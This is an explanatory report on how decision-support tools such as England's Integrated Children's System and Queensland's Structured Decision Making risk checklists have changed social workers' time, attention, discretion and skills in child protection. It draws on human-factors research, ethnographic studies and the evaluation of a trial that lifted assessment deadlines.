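# How decision-support tools change professional work: evidence from social work and child protection

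## What it means for a tool to change the task

Decision-support tools are forms, checklists, scores and computer programs that inform or structure decisions that people still make. Child protection agencies, the public bodies that respond when a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, have used them for decades. An agency that introduces one usually promises that practitioners (the social workers, caseworkers and call screeners who use the tool) will go on meeting families and deciding what to do, but with better information. Critics reply that a tool can also change the job itself. Practitioners may spend their time differently, notice different things and learn different skills, and children may be better or worse off as a result.

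Child protection agencies have good reasons to want decision-support tools that are more consistent than the judgement of whoever is on duty. *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (Saxena, 2023) describes American agencies with heavy workloads and high staff turnover, under public attack both for taking children from their parents and for failing children they left at home. Decades of research in psychology and medicine had also found that statistical formulas predicted outcomes more accurately than experts did.

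### The path of a case

A case begins with a referral, a report to the agency from a teacher, police officer, doctor, relative, neighbour or someone else that a child may be at risk. A call screener in the United States, or a social worker on a duty team in England, takes the report and, usually with a supervisor, decides whether to screen it in (send it for investigation) or screen it out (close it without one). National guidance in England allows one working day for this decision, and American hotlines often decide faster. The screener works before anyone from the agency has seen the child, using the caller's account, which may be second-hand or malicious, and whatever the agency's records hold about the family.

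In an investigation, a practitioner visits the home within hours if the report suggests immediate danger and within days otherwise. The practitioner sees the child, alone where possible, talks to the parents, looks at the bedrooms and the kitchen, and calls the school and the doctor. Police officers join in if someone may have committed a crime. The practitioner and a supervisor urgently need to decide whether the child can stay there that night, often based on one visit to people who have good reason to be guarded.

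Assessment is slower and wider, covering how the parents cope, what the child needs, what relatives could offer and whether things are likely to get worse. English guidance allows up to 45 working days from the referral; American states commonly give an investigator one or two months to reach a finding. By then the practitioner has more information, but also has other families' deadlines to meet. The agency may close the case, offer help, or draw up a plan that the practitioner then monitors. In England a conference of professionals from several services decides whether a child needs a formal protection plan. Except under short-term emergency powers, removing a child against the parents' wishes generally requires a court order (in Norway, a tribunal's decision), and the court relies heavily on what the practitioner has written.

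Tools enter this path at different points. An electronic recording system stores the case file as a set of standard forms, which practitioners fill in while the software tracks deadlines. England's Integrated Children's System, from the 2000s, was one example. An actuarial instrument is a checklist that assigns fixed points to answers, based on past cases. The practitioner answers each item, such as how many earlier reports there are on the family, and the total gives a risk level. An assessment template provides headings, such as risk factors and protective factors, for the practitioner to write under, and involves no scoring.

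A predictive risk model also produces a score, but computes it from records the agency already holds, without anyone having to answer questions. Researchers in Colorado have tested one in a randomised trial. The newest type of tool is the AI transcription tool, which records a conversation and drafts notes, summaries or assessments from it. All of these tools are normally used with a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews the output and makes the final decision. Practitioners can depart from a tool's recommendation, which they call an override.

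### The assumption that the rest of the job stays the same

Many plans for such a tool assume that the job is a series of separate steps, and that the tool can take over or improve one step without changing the steps before and after it. If this assumption is right, evaluators only need to compare the tool's predictions with those of unaided screeners. If the tool's predictions are more accurate, screening has improved.

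Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have criticized this view for more than forty years. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection" of the rest, mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails. Both are harder than the old job. Taking over is harder because skills fade without use, and a failure calls for more skill than usual. Watching is harder because the operator must judge whether the automatic control is working well, even though the company installed it because it does the work better than the operator. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also reported an experiment in which computer help made performance worse, because operators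 made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

Bainbridge's reasoning about skill and checking applies to social work better than her findings about plant operators do, because a social worker never hands a family over to an automatic controller. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, made the general point more strongly. The title refers to lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which designers used to divide up work. Dekker and Woods argued that no such division can succeed, since automation "transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines". They called the belief that automation leaves human practice unchanged the "substitution myth", a phrase that goes back to Sarter and colleagues (1997). Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, pointed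 out that someone who writes an essay on a computer instead of with a pencil may finish sooner but uses a different set of skills.

De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the lists in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up the original list for air traffic control in 1951. De Winter and Dodou argue that it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people automate what machines do better. They add that theories about how humans and machines work together are hard to test and don't help a designer decide whether to automate a particular function. They also point out that Fitts and his colleagues warned in the 1951 report about fading skills and the difficulty of taking over from a machine that breaks down.

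The claim that a tool will change the work is hard to test, because almost any outcome could seem to confirm it. It also doesn't specify whether the change is for the better. The claim becomes useful once someone names a particular change and looks for it.

### Why discretion matters on the front line

The changes to look for depend on what the job was like before the tool arrived. The standard account is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky. Lipsky grouped social workers with teachers, police officers and lower-court judges as officials who deal with the public face to face and have wide discretion, the authority to choose between lawful courses of action by their own judgement. Legislators and managers set the outline of policy, but the many separate decisions of these officials add up to the policy that citizens experience.

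Lipsky argued that discretion survives reformers' attempts to remove it partly because the situations officials face are too complicated for instructions written in advance. A missed medical appointment may be a sign of neglect, or the family's car may have broken down. The public also wants officials to respond to individuals with compassion as well as impartiality. Discretion supports workers' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that workers can do something for them. Adding rules may not reduce discretion, because rules can become so numerous and contradictory that officials have to enforce them selectively.

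The same officials never have enough time. They want to treat each client as an individual but have to process clients in bulk, so they develop shortcuts, including some that their managers would forbid but the agency depends on. They will fit any new tool into these ways of coping. Some will follow a fixed sequence of steps where they used to judge case by case (routinisation). Others will find a workaround, an unofficial way of satisfying the tool's requirements while doing the work differently.

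Discretion is not good in itself. Lipsky wrote that at worst it gives way to favouritism and stereotyping. Evans and Harris (2004), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion*, criticise other scholars for treating discretion as something social workers either have or have lost, and for taking its value for granted. They argue that it exists in degrees, which researchers should judge situation by situation. They also suggest that more rules may create more discretion, which is at least plausible because somebody has to decide which rule applies.

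### Five routes of change

A tool can change this work through time, attention, accountability, discretion and skill. Each route could lead to better practice or to worse.

The most obvious change is in how practitioners spend their time. Software that drafts home-visit notes could free an hour for a practitioner to spend with a family, while a long form could take that hour away. Families may not benefit even when a tool does save time. Bradshaw and colleagues cite the law of stretched systems, named by the researchers Woods and Hollnagel: organisations use any improvement to raise the pace or intensity of work. In a child protection office, that would mean more cases per worker.

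A decision-support tool can change what professionals pay attention to. It may draw together ten years of scattered reports and help a screener recognise a pattern that no single call would reveal, but it may also lead staff to overlook whatever has no field on the form. *Professionals' tinkering with standardised tools*, a study of two Norwegian child welfare offices, found that the tools gave staff new focal points, including lists of risk and protective factors, though staff kept considerable discretion over how to use them. Staff can also fill in a field without paying attention to its contents. Bainbridge, writing about plant operators who had to keep a log, remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

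A written record in a common format makes practitioners more accountable, because a supervisor, a judge or a parent can see the reasons for a decision and challenge them. It also gives managers something to count. Lipsky observed that agencies which cannot measure quality measure what they can, and that staff then change their behaviour to do well on the measure. In his example, an employment agency began to judge its counsellors by how many people they placed in jobs, and the counsellors turned to the clients who were easiest to place. The equivalent in child protection is process compliance, where practitioners complete the required forms and meet deadlines whether or not this helps the child.

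Discretion can do good or harm, for the reasons Evans and Harris give. A shared instrument could mean that two families in similar trouble receive similar treatment, whoever answers the phone. But a practitioner who notices something unusual about a family could be reluctant to act on it if overriding the instrument means extra paperwork and taking sole blame if things go wrong.

Skills can change too slowly for a short evaluation to detect. A good checklist could teach a newcomer what an experienced colleague looks for, but Bainbridge argued that people acquire working knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand. A social worker who has written two hundred assessments may well be able to correct a software-generated draft, but it is less clear how someone who has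 only ever corrected drafts would learn to do so.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a team investigates 100 families a month, and in 20 of them a child is in serious danger. For ten of those children, the danger shows only in the records, as a pattern across old reports. For the other ten, it shows only on a second home visit, once the parents have stopped preparing for the visitor. A second visit takes four hours including travel, and the team has 320 hours a month for these visits, enough for 80 families. Practitioners recognise six of the first ten children from the records. By spreading the second visits evenly across families, the team finds eight of the other ten, for a total of 14.

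The agency then introduces a structured risk assessment, which helps practitioners recognise nine of the ten children in the records. Each assessment takes two hours, and the team gets no extra staff. A hundred assessments take 200 hours, leaving 120 for second visits, enough for 30 families. Practitioners find three children through those visits, compared with eight before the assessment was introduced, so the total falls from 14 to 12.

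Anyone who evaluated only the reading of records would report a rise from 60 to 90 per cent, and would be correct. The loss occurs in home visiting, which the tool was never meant to affect. It does depend on the numbers. Every ten lost visits cost one child found, so the three extra children from the records are worth 30 visits, or 120 hours. An assessment that took less than 72 minutes would leave the team ahead, and a score that took no staff time would raise the total to 17. (The example ignores false alarms, which a better tool might reduce.)

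### Whether the human can provide the oversight

Agencies often respond to concerns about such dangers by pointing to the human in the loop. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined this defence using 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, which changes little in child protection because a person already makes the final decision. Fourteen emphasise officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm. The remaining seven require "meaningful" oversight without defining it, though they broadly call for a reviewer who can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and weighs all the relevant information.

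A requirement like this settles who makes the decision, but it does not show that the person can catch the tool's mistakes. Green reads the research as showing that people mostly cannot. They tend to defer to automated advice, a habit known as automation bias, which training reduces but does not remove. When they do override the advice, they often pick the wrong cases, so the advice may improve their accuracy overall while their overrides reduce it. Explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. A score may also shift the decision without anyone noticing. In simulated court cases, risk scores led judges, law students and lay people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

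An agency adopts a model because it predicts better than staff do, then relies on staff to correct its predictions, a circularity Bainbridge would have recognised. The arrangement is less circular in child protection, because practitioners often have information that is missing from the records the model uses, such as what a screener heard from the caller. Much of Green's evidence comes from laboratories, courts and policing, and he acknowledges a study from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child protection staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. His case is strongest as an argument that an agency offering human review as its safeguard bears the burden of showing that the review works.

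Green also worries about who gets blamed when a tool is wrong. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although by his own account the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The people who had chosen the system were not held responsible. A caseworker who signs off a risk score could likewise be blamed for the tool's error.

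Green wants agencies to justify in writing that an algorithm suits the decision at all, not simply to remove the human reviewer. Before adopting it, they would test how people perform with it, first with lay volunteers and then with practitioners. They would also need public approval and would continue monitoring afterwards. He sees some promise in asking people to record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. None of the policies he surveyed required agencies to test people and the algorithm together before using it.

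## England's Integrated Children's System

The Integrated Children's System was a national scheme for recording social work with children in England and Wales. The government prescribed the forms and the order and deadlines for completing them, and councils bought software that met these requirements. The system covered cases from first contact through to family support or removal into care. It did not score families or recommend decisions, so any effect on practice came through the information the forms required, the time staff had to complete them and how managers used the results.

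### Why the government wanted a standard record

In the 1990s social workers concentrated on alleged incidents of abuse and paid too little attention to a child's everyday care. *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (Munro, 2011), led for the government by Eileen Munro, a professor at the London School of Economics, reports that most investigations ended with no further action and that many parents struggling with domestic violence or mental illness got no help. In 2000 the government issued the Framework for the Assessment of Children in Need and their Families, which asked social workers to look at the child's development, the parents' ability to meet the child's needs, and the wider family and its surroundings. It also made the first response to a referral a separate stage, the initial assessment.

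Eight-year-old Victoria Climbié died in London that year after months of abuse by her great-aunt and the great-aunt's partner. Lord Laming's public inquiry (2003) heavily criticised how social services had handled referrals and assessments. Wastell, White and Broadhurst, in *The Chiasmus of Design*, recall its finding that staff in two London boroughs had tended to assume anonymous callers were malicious. A family friend who reported Victoria twice had asked to remain anonymous.

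A standard electronic record seemed a sensible response. Software could prompt social workers for missing information, keep a permanent log of who had done what and when, and show the government whether each council was seeing children promptly.

### One referral, step by step

In a hypothetical referral from 2009, a teacher phones to say that a seven-year-old boy is coming to school hungry and has a bruise he will not explain. He has a two-year-old sister and a 14-year-old brother. A clerk logs the call, which goes into the assessment team's electronic inbox, and the team has one working day to decide what to do.

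The team decided to assess the family, which gave a social worker seven working days from the referral to see the children, talk to the parents, contact the school and the health visitor, write everything up and get a manager's approval. (The government extended this to ten working days in 2010.) The form typically ran to ten pages, with more than twenty boxes for free text on matters such as "self-care skills" and the "family's social integration". Each child needed a separate record, so this family needed three. After 24 hours the software locked what the social worker had typed, and correcting it required special permission.

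On the seventh day the social worker concluded that the boy might be suffering significant harm, the legal threshold for a child protection enquiry. The council held a strategy discussion with the police and health services. The Childhood Wellbeing Research Centre's *The impact of more flexible assessment practices* (2012) sets out the deadlines that followed. A child protection conference had to meet within 15 working days of the strategy discussion, and a smaller group of professionals and family members within ten working days of the conference to work out the details of any protection plan. The social worker also had 35 working days to complete a core assessment, a much fuller study of the child and the family.

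In this case the conference was due by day 22 and the core assessment by day 42, so the conference could decide, four weeks before the assessment was due, whether the boy needed a protection plan.

The dates in the record were also used to produce performance figures. In the year to March 2011, councils in England completed 64 per cent of initial assessments within seven working days and 75 per cent of core assessments within 35. The figures did not distinguish careless delays from sensible ones. In the trade magazine *Community Care*, White, Broadhurst and Wastell quote a team manager who complained that the software had no box for explaining a missed deadline. An assessment counted as late even if the social worker had visited several times and nobody had opened the door.

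### What researchers saw in the offices

The first warnings came from pilot sites in England and Wales, where Bell, Shaw and colleagues (2007) carried out a formative evaluation, which aims to improve a scheme while it is still being developed. According to Wastell and colleagues, this and other pilot studies recorded complaints about extra work and excessive bureaucracy, which the system's designers apparently dismissed as implementation problems. Their response had some basis, since staff often complain about new software and then get used to it. The complaints alone could not show whether the problems would last.

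Wastell, White, Broadhurst and Chris Hall began an ethnographic study of the system in everyday use in 2007. They followed 15 initial assessment teams in five local authorities: a London borough, a county, a metropolitan borough in the north of England, a unitary authority and a rural authority in Wales. They estimate that they spent about 240 days observing staff and reading documents. They also ran ten focus groups and conducted 60 formal interviews.

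In four of the five authorities, staff received more contacts and referrals than they could manage. A team leader with 50 new contacts in her inbox said she had to clear them by the end of the day and so was "looking to close cases not open them". Teams sent referrals back for more information or passed them to another agency. Staff said they routinely closed cases about children over 13, reasoning that these children must have lived with their problems for a long time and be quite resilient. One authority responded to the first two reports of domestic violence in a household with an automatic letter to the parents, and visited only after the third.

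When a case did reach a social worker, the assessment usually rested on one home visit. The deadline stayed the same even if the school was on holiday or the health visitor was off sick, and some social workers closed the case without the missing information. One manager told a social worker that the form had a question about whether the child had been seen but not about who had seen them, so a teacher's sighting would count. The social worker wondered what the point of the assessment was.

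Social workers at all five sites practised what was known as "front and backing". They filled in the referral section at the start of the form and the outcome section at the end, but skipped the pages about the child in between. They also copied text between siblings' records. One social worker described writing in the plural, "the children presented", so that the same passage could be used for the whole family. The researchers read 65 children's records at one site and found it hard to form a picture of any child from the fragments in the boxes.

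In a more careful workaround, some staff logged an initial assessment as complete to meet the target, then kept the case open for "review" while they found out more. Children probably benefited, because somebody was still making enquiries. But the unfinished assessment would have counted as complete in the performance figures, and staff could keep doing this only as long as inspectors didn't notice.

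Wastell and colleagues described these practices as creating "latent conditions for error", a term from the psychologist James Reason. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers build into a system, usually without knowing it. They may do no harm for years, until they coincide with someone's mistake. For example, a seven-day limit may cause no trouble in a quiet week, but when the school is closed and two other families are in crisis, it gives a social worker a reason to decide that an ambiguous referral is probably nothing.

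Staff also said that recording left too little time for families, but *The Chiasmus of Design* gives no figure for the hours they spent at the screen. The evidence on time is therefore weaker than the evidence on shortcuts. In a later paper, *When policy o'erleaps itself*, White, Wastell and colleagues (2010) blamed the way the government had developed the system and the importance it gave to audit and inspection.

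### From a story to a set of fields

In *Changes in the Form of Knowledge in Social Work* (2008), Nigel Parton, a social work scholar at the University of Huddersfield, argued that social work was moving from the "social" to the "informational". Social workers had traditionally come to know people through relationships and written accounts of their lives in which one event helped to explain the next. A database needs separate items that someone can enter, retrieve and recombine. Parton worried that practitioners who worked with databases would increasingly think in terms of separate items too, and that whatever did not fit a category would count for less.

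Research on the forms supports part of this. White, Hall and Peckover (2008), as summarised by the Childhood Wellbeing Research Centre, found that splitting an assessment into headed boxes broke up the narrative and left the reader to piece the child's story together. A judge or a new social worker reading the file would face the same problem.

It is less clear that the forms changed how social workers thought. Those in the ethnography laughed about the middle pages and went straight to their analysis, which suggests that they still had a view of the family and saw the boxes as an obstacle to writing it down. Parton may be right about newer staff, who had never worked any other way. The ethnographers noticed that newcomers in particular had come to see the speed of the work as normal.

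### How much of this was the system's doing

The ethnography is good evidence that these practices existed and were not confined to one badly run office. It does not establish how common most of them were. It also cannot show that children were in more danger than they had been with paper files, because the researchers had no offices without the system for comparison and no observations from before it arrived. Wastell and colleagues, who describe their own tone as "designedly polemical", nevertheless claim that the system increased the potential for error.

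One of the shortcuts they observed, routinely treating anonymous referrals as malicious, predates the Integrated Children's System. Laming had found exactly this in the Climbié case, and Lipsky had described overloaded officials taking shortcuts of this general kind in 1980. The deadlines therefore did not create such habits, though they may have made them worse.

Workload is a rival explanation for the risky shortcuts. Teams with fewer referrals and better resources relied on them less, although deadlines dominated their work too. According to a University of Nottingham press release, *Computer system fails the children it was designed to protect* (2008), the latent conditions might do little harm where staffing was good, but would become increasingly dangerous where referrals were high and staff were inexperienced or off sick. On this reading, the system did harm in combination with staff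 shortages, and a council could have reduced the danger by fixing either the system or the staffing.

Some of the findings hardly need a comparison group. Workers could not have skipped the middle of a form without the form, and they would have had no reason to log unfinished assessments as complete unless someone was counting completed ones. These practices are plainly linked to the system, but it is not clear that they led to harm. In the case files, the researchers often found repeated initial assessments, each more serious than the last, before a team took the case on. This could have happened because teams closed cases too early or because families' problems were getting worse.

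There is also a serious case for standard forms and deadlines. Munro, who wanted far fewer of them, accepted that the government had introduced so many rules because of "well-founded concerns about standards and practice". In the interim report of the same review, Munro granted that rules and procedures may help achieve a minimum standard of practice. They deal well with typical cases, and most cases are fairly typical. They also let a police officer or a doctor know what to expect from a social worker. Even in the ethnography, most practitioners welcomed electronic recording in principle but objected to the form's length and to questions that did not fit their cases.

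A child whom nobody visits for three weeks is also at risk, and a deadline is a crude but effective way to prevent such gaps. The disagreement is about whether the deadlines and forms did more good than harm, and the ethnography could not measure their benefits.

### Munro's diagnosis

By late 2008 the system was in political trouble. A 17-month-old boy whom the press called Baby P had died in Haringey, one of the boroughs involved in the Climbié case. After the trial that followed, newspapers reported that computer work was keeping social workers from families. UNISON, a trade union with many social worker members, questioned whether the system was fit for purpose and reported that staff were avoiding it "when they can get away with it". In June 2010 a new government asked Munro to review child protection as a whole.

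Munro reached conclusions close to those of the ethnographers, but not independently. White sat on the review's reference group, and both White and Wastell belonged to its information technology group. The review also drew on visits to councils, meetings with 250 children and young people, and about 550 responses to a survey about bureaucracy in *Community Care*. The respondents chose to take part, so they may have been more frustrated by bureaucracy than people who didn't respond.

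The central diagnosis was that child protection had developed a compliance culture. Staff put so much effort into following procedures and keeping records to prove it that they had too little time and attention left to consider whether children were getting effective help. Professionals often felt they had to complete a form before a child could get support, even when the need was obvious. In many councils, one social worker did the initial assessment and another did the core assessment, and the second often started from scratch. The main national guidance on how agencies should work together had become 55 times longer than it was in 1974. The Climbié inquiry had found 13 separate documents of policies, procedures and guidance for staff in Haringey's children's services, which suggests that a shortage of written guidance had not been the problem there either.

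Some of the compliance rested on a misunderstanding. Frontline workers believed that Ofsted, the children's services inspectorate, cared most about process, but Ofsted had published guidance explaining that its inspectors would focus on the quality of assessments and on whether the response was timely for the individual child. Munro argued that people respond to how they think others will judge them, and that senior managers concentrate on what is easily measured because they can control it. If so, abolishing a target might not change behaviour for some time.

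Munro and David Lane, also of the London School of Economics, drew a diagram of how the harm could reinforce itself. In the diagram, prescribing more of how social workers do their job makes the work less satisfying, so more staff fall ill or leave. Those who remain take on larger caseloads and have less time to build relationships with families. Children then do worse, which makes the work even less satisfying. The diagram does not include the size of these effects, so it is best read as a hypothesis. It suggests why a short pilot might miss the largest harms, since a council takes years to lose its experienced staff.

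On technology, Munro drew on the same human factors tradition as Dekker and Woods, and argued that a new system "alters the tasks that humans are expected to perform". The review still called recording a key social work task and recommended software that would preserve the story of a family. It said that frontline workers' needs should normally come first when they clashed with managers' wish for data. Munro also warned ministers that removing rules would not bring the desired improvements unless councils built expertise and learned from feedback at the same time.

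The government had already ended the requirement to use the prescribed recording system by the time the final report appeared in May 2011, but most councils still had software built around that system.

### Lifting the deadlines

The review also led to something closer to an experiment, in which eight councils could depart from some national rules on assessments. Cumbria, Gateshead, Hackney, Knowsley and Westminster had asked for permission to set aside the national deadlines for assessments, and Munro's interim report envisaged a six-month suspension. All but Gateshead eventually took part, along with Hammersmith and Fulham, Islington, Kensington and Chelsea, and Wandsworth. All eight could replace the initial and core assessments with a single assessment, six could set their own time limits for it, and two could change the timing of child protection conferences.

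If the deadlines caused the behaviour the ethnographers saw, lifting them should have made assessments slower and fuller again. Neglect and delay should also have returned if the deadlines had been preventing them. One practitioner had told Munro's review that removing timescales would improve some people's work, let others put off decisions indefinitely and make no difference to the rest.

The Department for Education commissioned the Childhood Wellbeing Research Centre to evaluate the trial between April and July 2012. One of the evaluators, Emily Munro, had analysed evidence for the review. She is not related to Eileen Munro. The researchers read documents from all eight councils. In three of them, they also interviewed 33 social workers and managers and seven professionals from other agencies, and examined 22 case records. They identified the councils only by letter.

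Six of the eight councils soon used their freedom to set a deadline, requiring staff to complete the single assessment within either 35 or 45 working days. The old rules had set the same limits, 35 days for a core assessment alone and 45 for both assessments together. Most of the staff interviewed were glad to have an upper limit. Staff no longer had to finish an initial assessment within ten working days.

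Social workers said having more time made a real difference to some families. Staff could fit visits around a family's routine and leave the hardest questions until a second or third visit. One social worker recalled that she or he had once told parents their children could not go to football because the assessment was due. A team manager said that in domestic violence cases, the social worker needs to see the mother alone, find out whether her partner is monitoring her calls or opening her post, and work out how to involve him without putting her in more danger. The manager thought this was impossible in seven or ten days.

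Council C kept the most useful figures. Two of its teams tried the single assessment, with a limit of 45 working days.

| Council C | Before the trial | During the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Children seen within five working days of referral | 74% | 40% |
| Assessments with one or two visits | 56% | 26% |
| Assessments with three to five visits | 27% | 46% |
| Assessments with six to ten visits | 8% | 26% |
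| Assessments completed within 50 days | 96% | 79% |
| Average time to complete an assessment | 44 days | 43 days |
| Average time a case stayed open | 70 days | 73 days |

During the trial, social workers made many more visits before finishing an assessment, but the total number of visits per case hardly changed. Previously they had made many of these visits after completing the form, so the old deadlines had mostly affected when they visited. The timing matters because the assessment shapes the plan, and one based on four visits should be better informed than one based on a single visit.

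The table's first row shows that most children waited longer to be seen, although social workers still saw children within 24 hours when they suspected significant harm. This trade-off is worrying because the ethnography showed that staff may know little about a referral when they decide it is not urgent.

If staff in Council C logged unfinished assessments as complete before the trial, as staff elsewhere did, the 96 per cent figure is too high and the apparent slowdown too large. Performance also improved during the trial, with the share of cases taking more than 50 days falling from 33 per cent in late 2011 to 11 per cent in early 2012. One of the teams had begun to review any case still open after 26 working days, which may have helped.

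The formal time limit alone did not determine how quickly councils completed assessments. Council G completed 77 per cent of its assessments within 20 working days, compared with 8 per cent in Council C. Two councils set no fixed limit. In one, a fifth of assessments took more than 60 working days, while in the other only 8 per cent took 45 days or more.

Delay did return in one kind of case, referrals that needed no further action. Social workers had closed these quickly under the old rules. Without an early deadline, writing them up became a low priority, and some families were left waiting to hear that the council would not be involved. A manager noticed that an open case was also "a good defence" against being given another one. Some councils' software no longer reminded staff when an assessment was due, and some social workers asked for the reminders back.

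Council A found that its structure depended on quick assessments, because its triage team had only enough staff to assess families for two or three weeks before passing them on. When the team kept cases longer, work backed up, and managers decided that they could not allow the extra time permanently. In Council C, one busy team had started to use the flexible timescales to cope with its workload, which let it postpone work but did not give it more staff.

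The trial also changed the forms, which gives some evidence on Parton's argument. The councils' new forms kept the broad headings of the national framework but generally had fewer boxes. Most social workers liked them, and the researchers also found the assessments they read easier to follow as accounts of a child's life. A few social workers missed the boxes, which had reminded them what to look for. National guidance from 2009 did not require staff to complete every section of the core assessment form. Staff who felt obliged to do so must have been following local policy or lacked the confidence to leave a box empty. A tool can evidently reduce how much discretion staff use, even when national guidance allows it.

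The trial was inconclusive on recording time. Some social workers said the shorter forms had freed time for families. Others found that with more time they collected more information, which they then had to analyse and write up. The evaluators had too little data on how staff spent their days to say which experience was more common.

It is also unclear whether the assessments got better. The researchers rated 13 of the 22 they read as good, but they had no time to rate any from before the trial for comparison. Some assessments left out fathers and other men, and very few referred to research. Extra time did not always go to the most complicated families, and in two councils skill was a more important limit than time. Council A reported that its slower cases reflected gaps in staff training, and Council E thought that its quicker assessments, made when there were child protection concerns,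 were on the whole better than the slow ones.

Council B tested allowing up to 45 working days, instead of 15, between a strategy discussion and a child protection conference, and brought parents and professionals together in the first five days to plan some immediate help. Of 71 children, 28 went to a conference within the usual 15 days, and 23 of them needed a protection plan. The other 43 took the slower route, and only 12 of them went to a conference at all. Staff had sent the children who seemed to be in most danger down the faster route, so the two groups were different from the start, and early help may not be why the remaining 31 didn't go to a conference.

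The whole trial has a similar weakness. The councils had volunteered, and at least one, Hackney, was far from typical because it had already reorganised its social workers into small teams, each with a coordinator who did all the data entry. The councils also changed their forms, deadlines and supervision at around the same time, and supplied much of the data themselves. Even so, the trial is better evidence about the deadlines than the ethnography is, because it shows what happened when the deadlines were removed. Both predictions came partly true. Staff gathered more information before reaching a judgement, and less urgent cases were delayed. The early deadline had forced social workers to judge too soon, but it had also ensured that somebody looked at every case.

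### The rules that followed

The evaluation helped shape new national guidance. According to the Department for Education's *The impact of more flexible assessment practices* (2014), a follow-up to the trial, the guidance came into force on 5 April 2013 and ended the requirement for separate initial and core assessments. It set the 45-day limit that still applies, and kept the one-day limit for the first decision and the 15-day limit for holding a child protection conference.

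This was roughly the arrangement that most of the trial councils had chosen. The total time allowed was still 45 days, previously split into ten and 35, but social workers no longer had to finish a judgement in the first fortnight. Under the guidance, social workers should record why an assessment takes longer than 45 days, which the team manager in *Community Care* had been unable to do. The change did not reduce the number of visits, conversations and decisions that social workers have to write up, and councils have more recently turned to AI transcription tools for help with that.

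## Structured Decision Making in Queensland

Under England's Integrated Children's System, social workers had to record prescribed information by set dates, but they judged for themselves how much risk a child faced. From 2006 to 2022, staff in Queensland, Australia, also had to give each family a risk score, using a checklist called the family risk evaluation. The checklist was one of a set of tools known as Structured Decision Making. Researchers have studied how practitioners used it, whether it held back their skills and how well its scores predicted later investigations.

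### How the tools work

The Children's Research Center, part of an American non-profit organisation now called Evident Change, developed Structured Decision Making. By 2015 four of Australia's eight states and territories had adopted at least part of it (De Bortoli, Ogloff and colleagues, 2015, *Preliminary Evaluation of Structured Professional Judgment to Assess Removal in Child Protection*).

Each tool supports a different decision. In Queensland, staff who took referrals used one tool to decide whether to screen a report in and another to decide how quickly to respond. Investigators then completed a safety assessment, which determines whether the child can stay with the family during the investigation (Queensland Law Handbook, 2022). The family risk evaluation helped them decide whether the agency should keep working with the family afterwards. Two more assessments, of the parents' and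 the child's strengths and needs, helped them plan that work.

Some of the tools do not use points. The *Queensland Child Protection Guide 2.1* (Queensland Department of Child Safety, Youth and Women, 2019) is for teachers, doctors and other professionals who are concerned about a child. They answer yes-or-no questions to reach a recommendation.

The family risk evaluation was an actuarial instrument. The designers of such a tool search past cases for characteristics more common among families the agency later dealt with again. These become the items on the form, with points for neglect, abuse or both. An item doesn't have to be a plausible cause of harm. *An evaluation of the racial equity of the actuarial Family risk assessment* (Jenkins and Tilbury, 2024) gives the example of having received services before, which can add points simply because such families come back more often.

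### One family's score

South Australia's version of the form has 17 items and appears in the Department for Child Protection's *Initial Risk Assessment for Abuse and Neglect Policy and Procedures Manual* (2021). Suppose the English family with the hungry, bruised seven-year-old lived in Adelaide. He has a two-year-old sister and a 14-year-old brother, and their mother is raising all three alone. She has left a violent partner, was treated for depression five years ago and was arrested for shoplifting at 17. The agency has accepted one earlier report about the family, for neglect.

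| Item | Answer | Neglect | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reports accepted for a response (two items) | One, for neglect | 0 | 0 |
| Type of current report | Neglect and abuse | 1 | 1 |
| Children in the household | Three | 1 | 1 |
| Only one caregiver | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Domestic violence, past or current | Past | 1 | 1 |
| Caregiver ever arrested | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Caregiver's mental health concern, past or current | Past | 0 | 1 |
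| Age of youngest child | Two | 0 | 0 |
| The other eight items | None apply | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **4** | **5** |

On either scale, a score of 1 or less is low risk, 2 to 4 is moderate and 5 or more is high. The family's overall level is the higher of the two, so it is high risk, and the recommended response is to continue working with it. A high-risk family whose case stays open should have three face-to-face contacts a month, compared with two at moderate risk.

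Without the shoplifting arrest, the abuse score would be 4 and the recommendation would be to close the case unless there were unresolved safety issues. Any cut-off produces borderline cases like this one. A more specific problem with the form is that it counts allegations, so the point for an abuse report stays even if the investigator establishes that the boy got his bruise playing football.

The worker then checks for overrides. Four conditions, including a non-accidental injury to a child under three, raise the level to high whatever the score. The worker may also raise the level by one step if it seems too low and a supervisor agrees, but may not lower it. North Carolina's *SDM Risk Assessment Policy & Procedures Manual* (2025) allows a change of one step in either direction.

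South Australian staff can still depart from the recommended response if they record their reasons. With a manager's approval, they may also close some high-risk cases if the score comes only from past events and the caregivers have none of the current problems the form covers. The mother in the example might qualify. The agency leaves the final decision to staff but makes it easier for them to raise a family's risk level than to lower it.

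### The case for scoring

De Bortoli and colleagues point out that the least experienced staff typically do most of the direct work with families, and that practitioners with incomplete or conflicting information tend to rely on intuition and on shortcuts they can't easily explain. A scored form ensures that every worker considers the same factors and gives them the same weight. It should also help an understaffed agency direct workers to the families most likely to need them, which is the South Australian manual's main justification.

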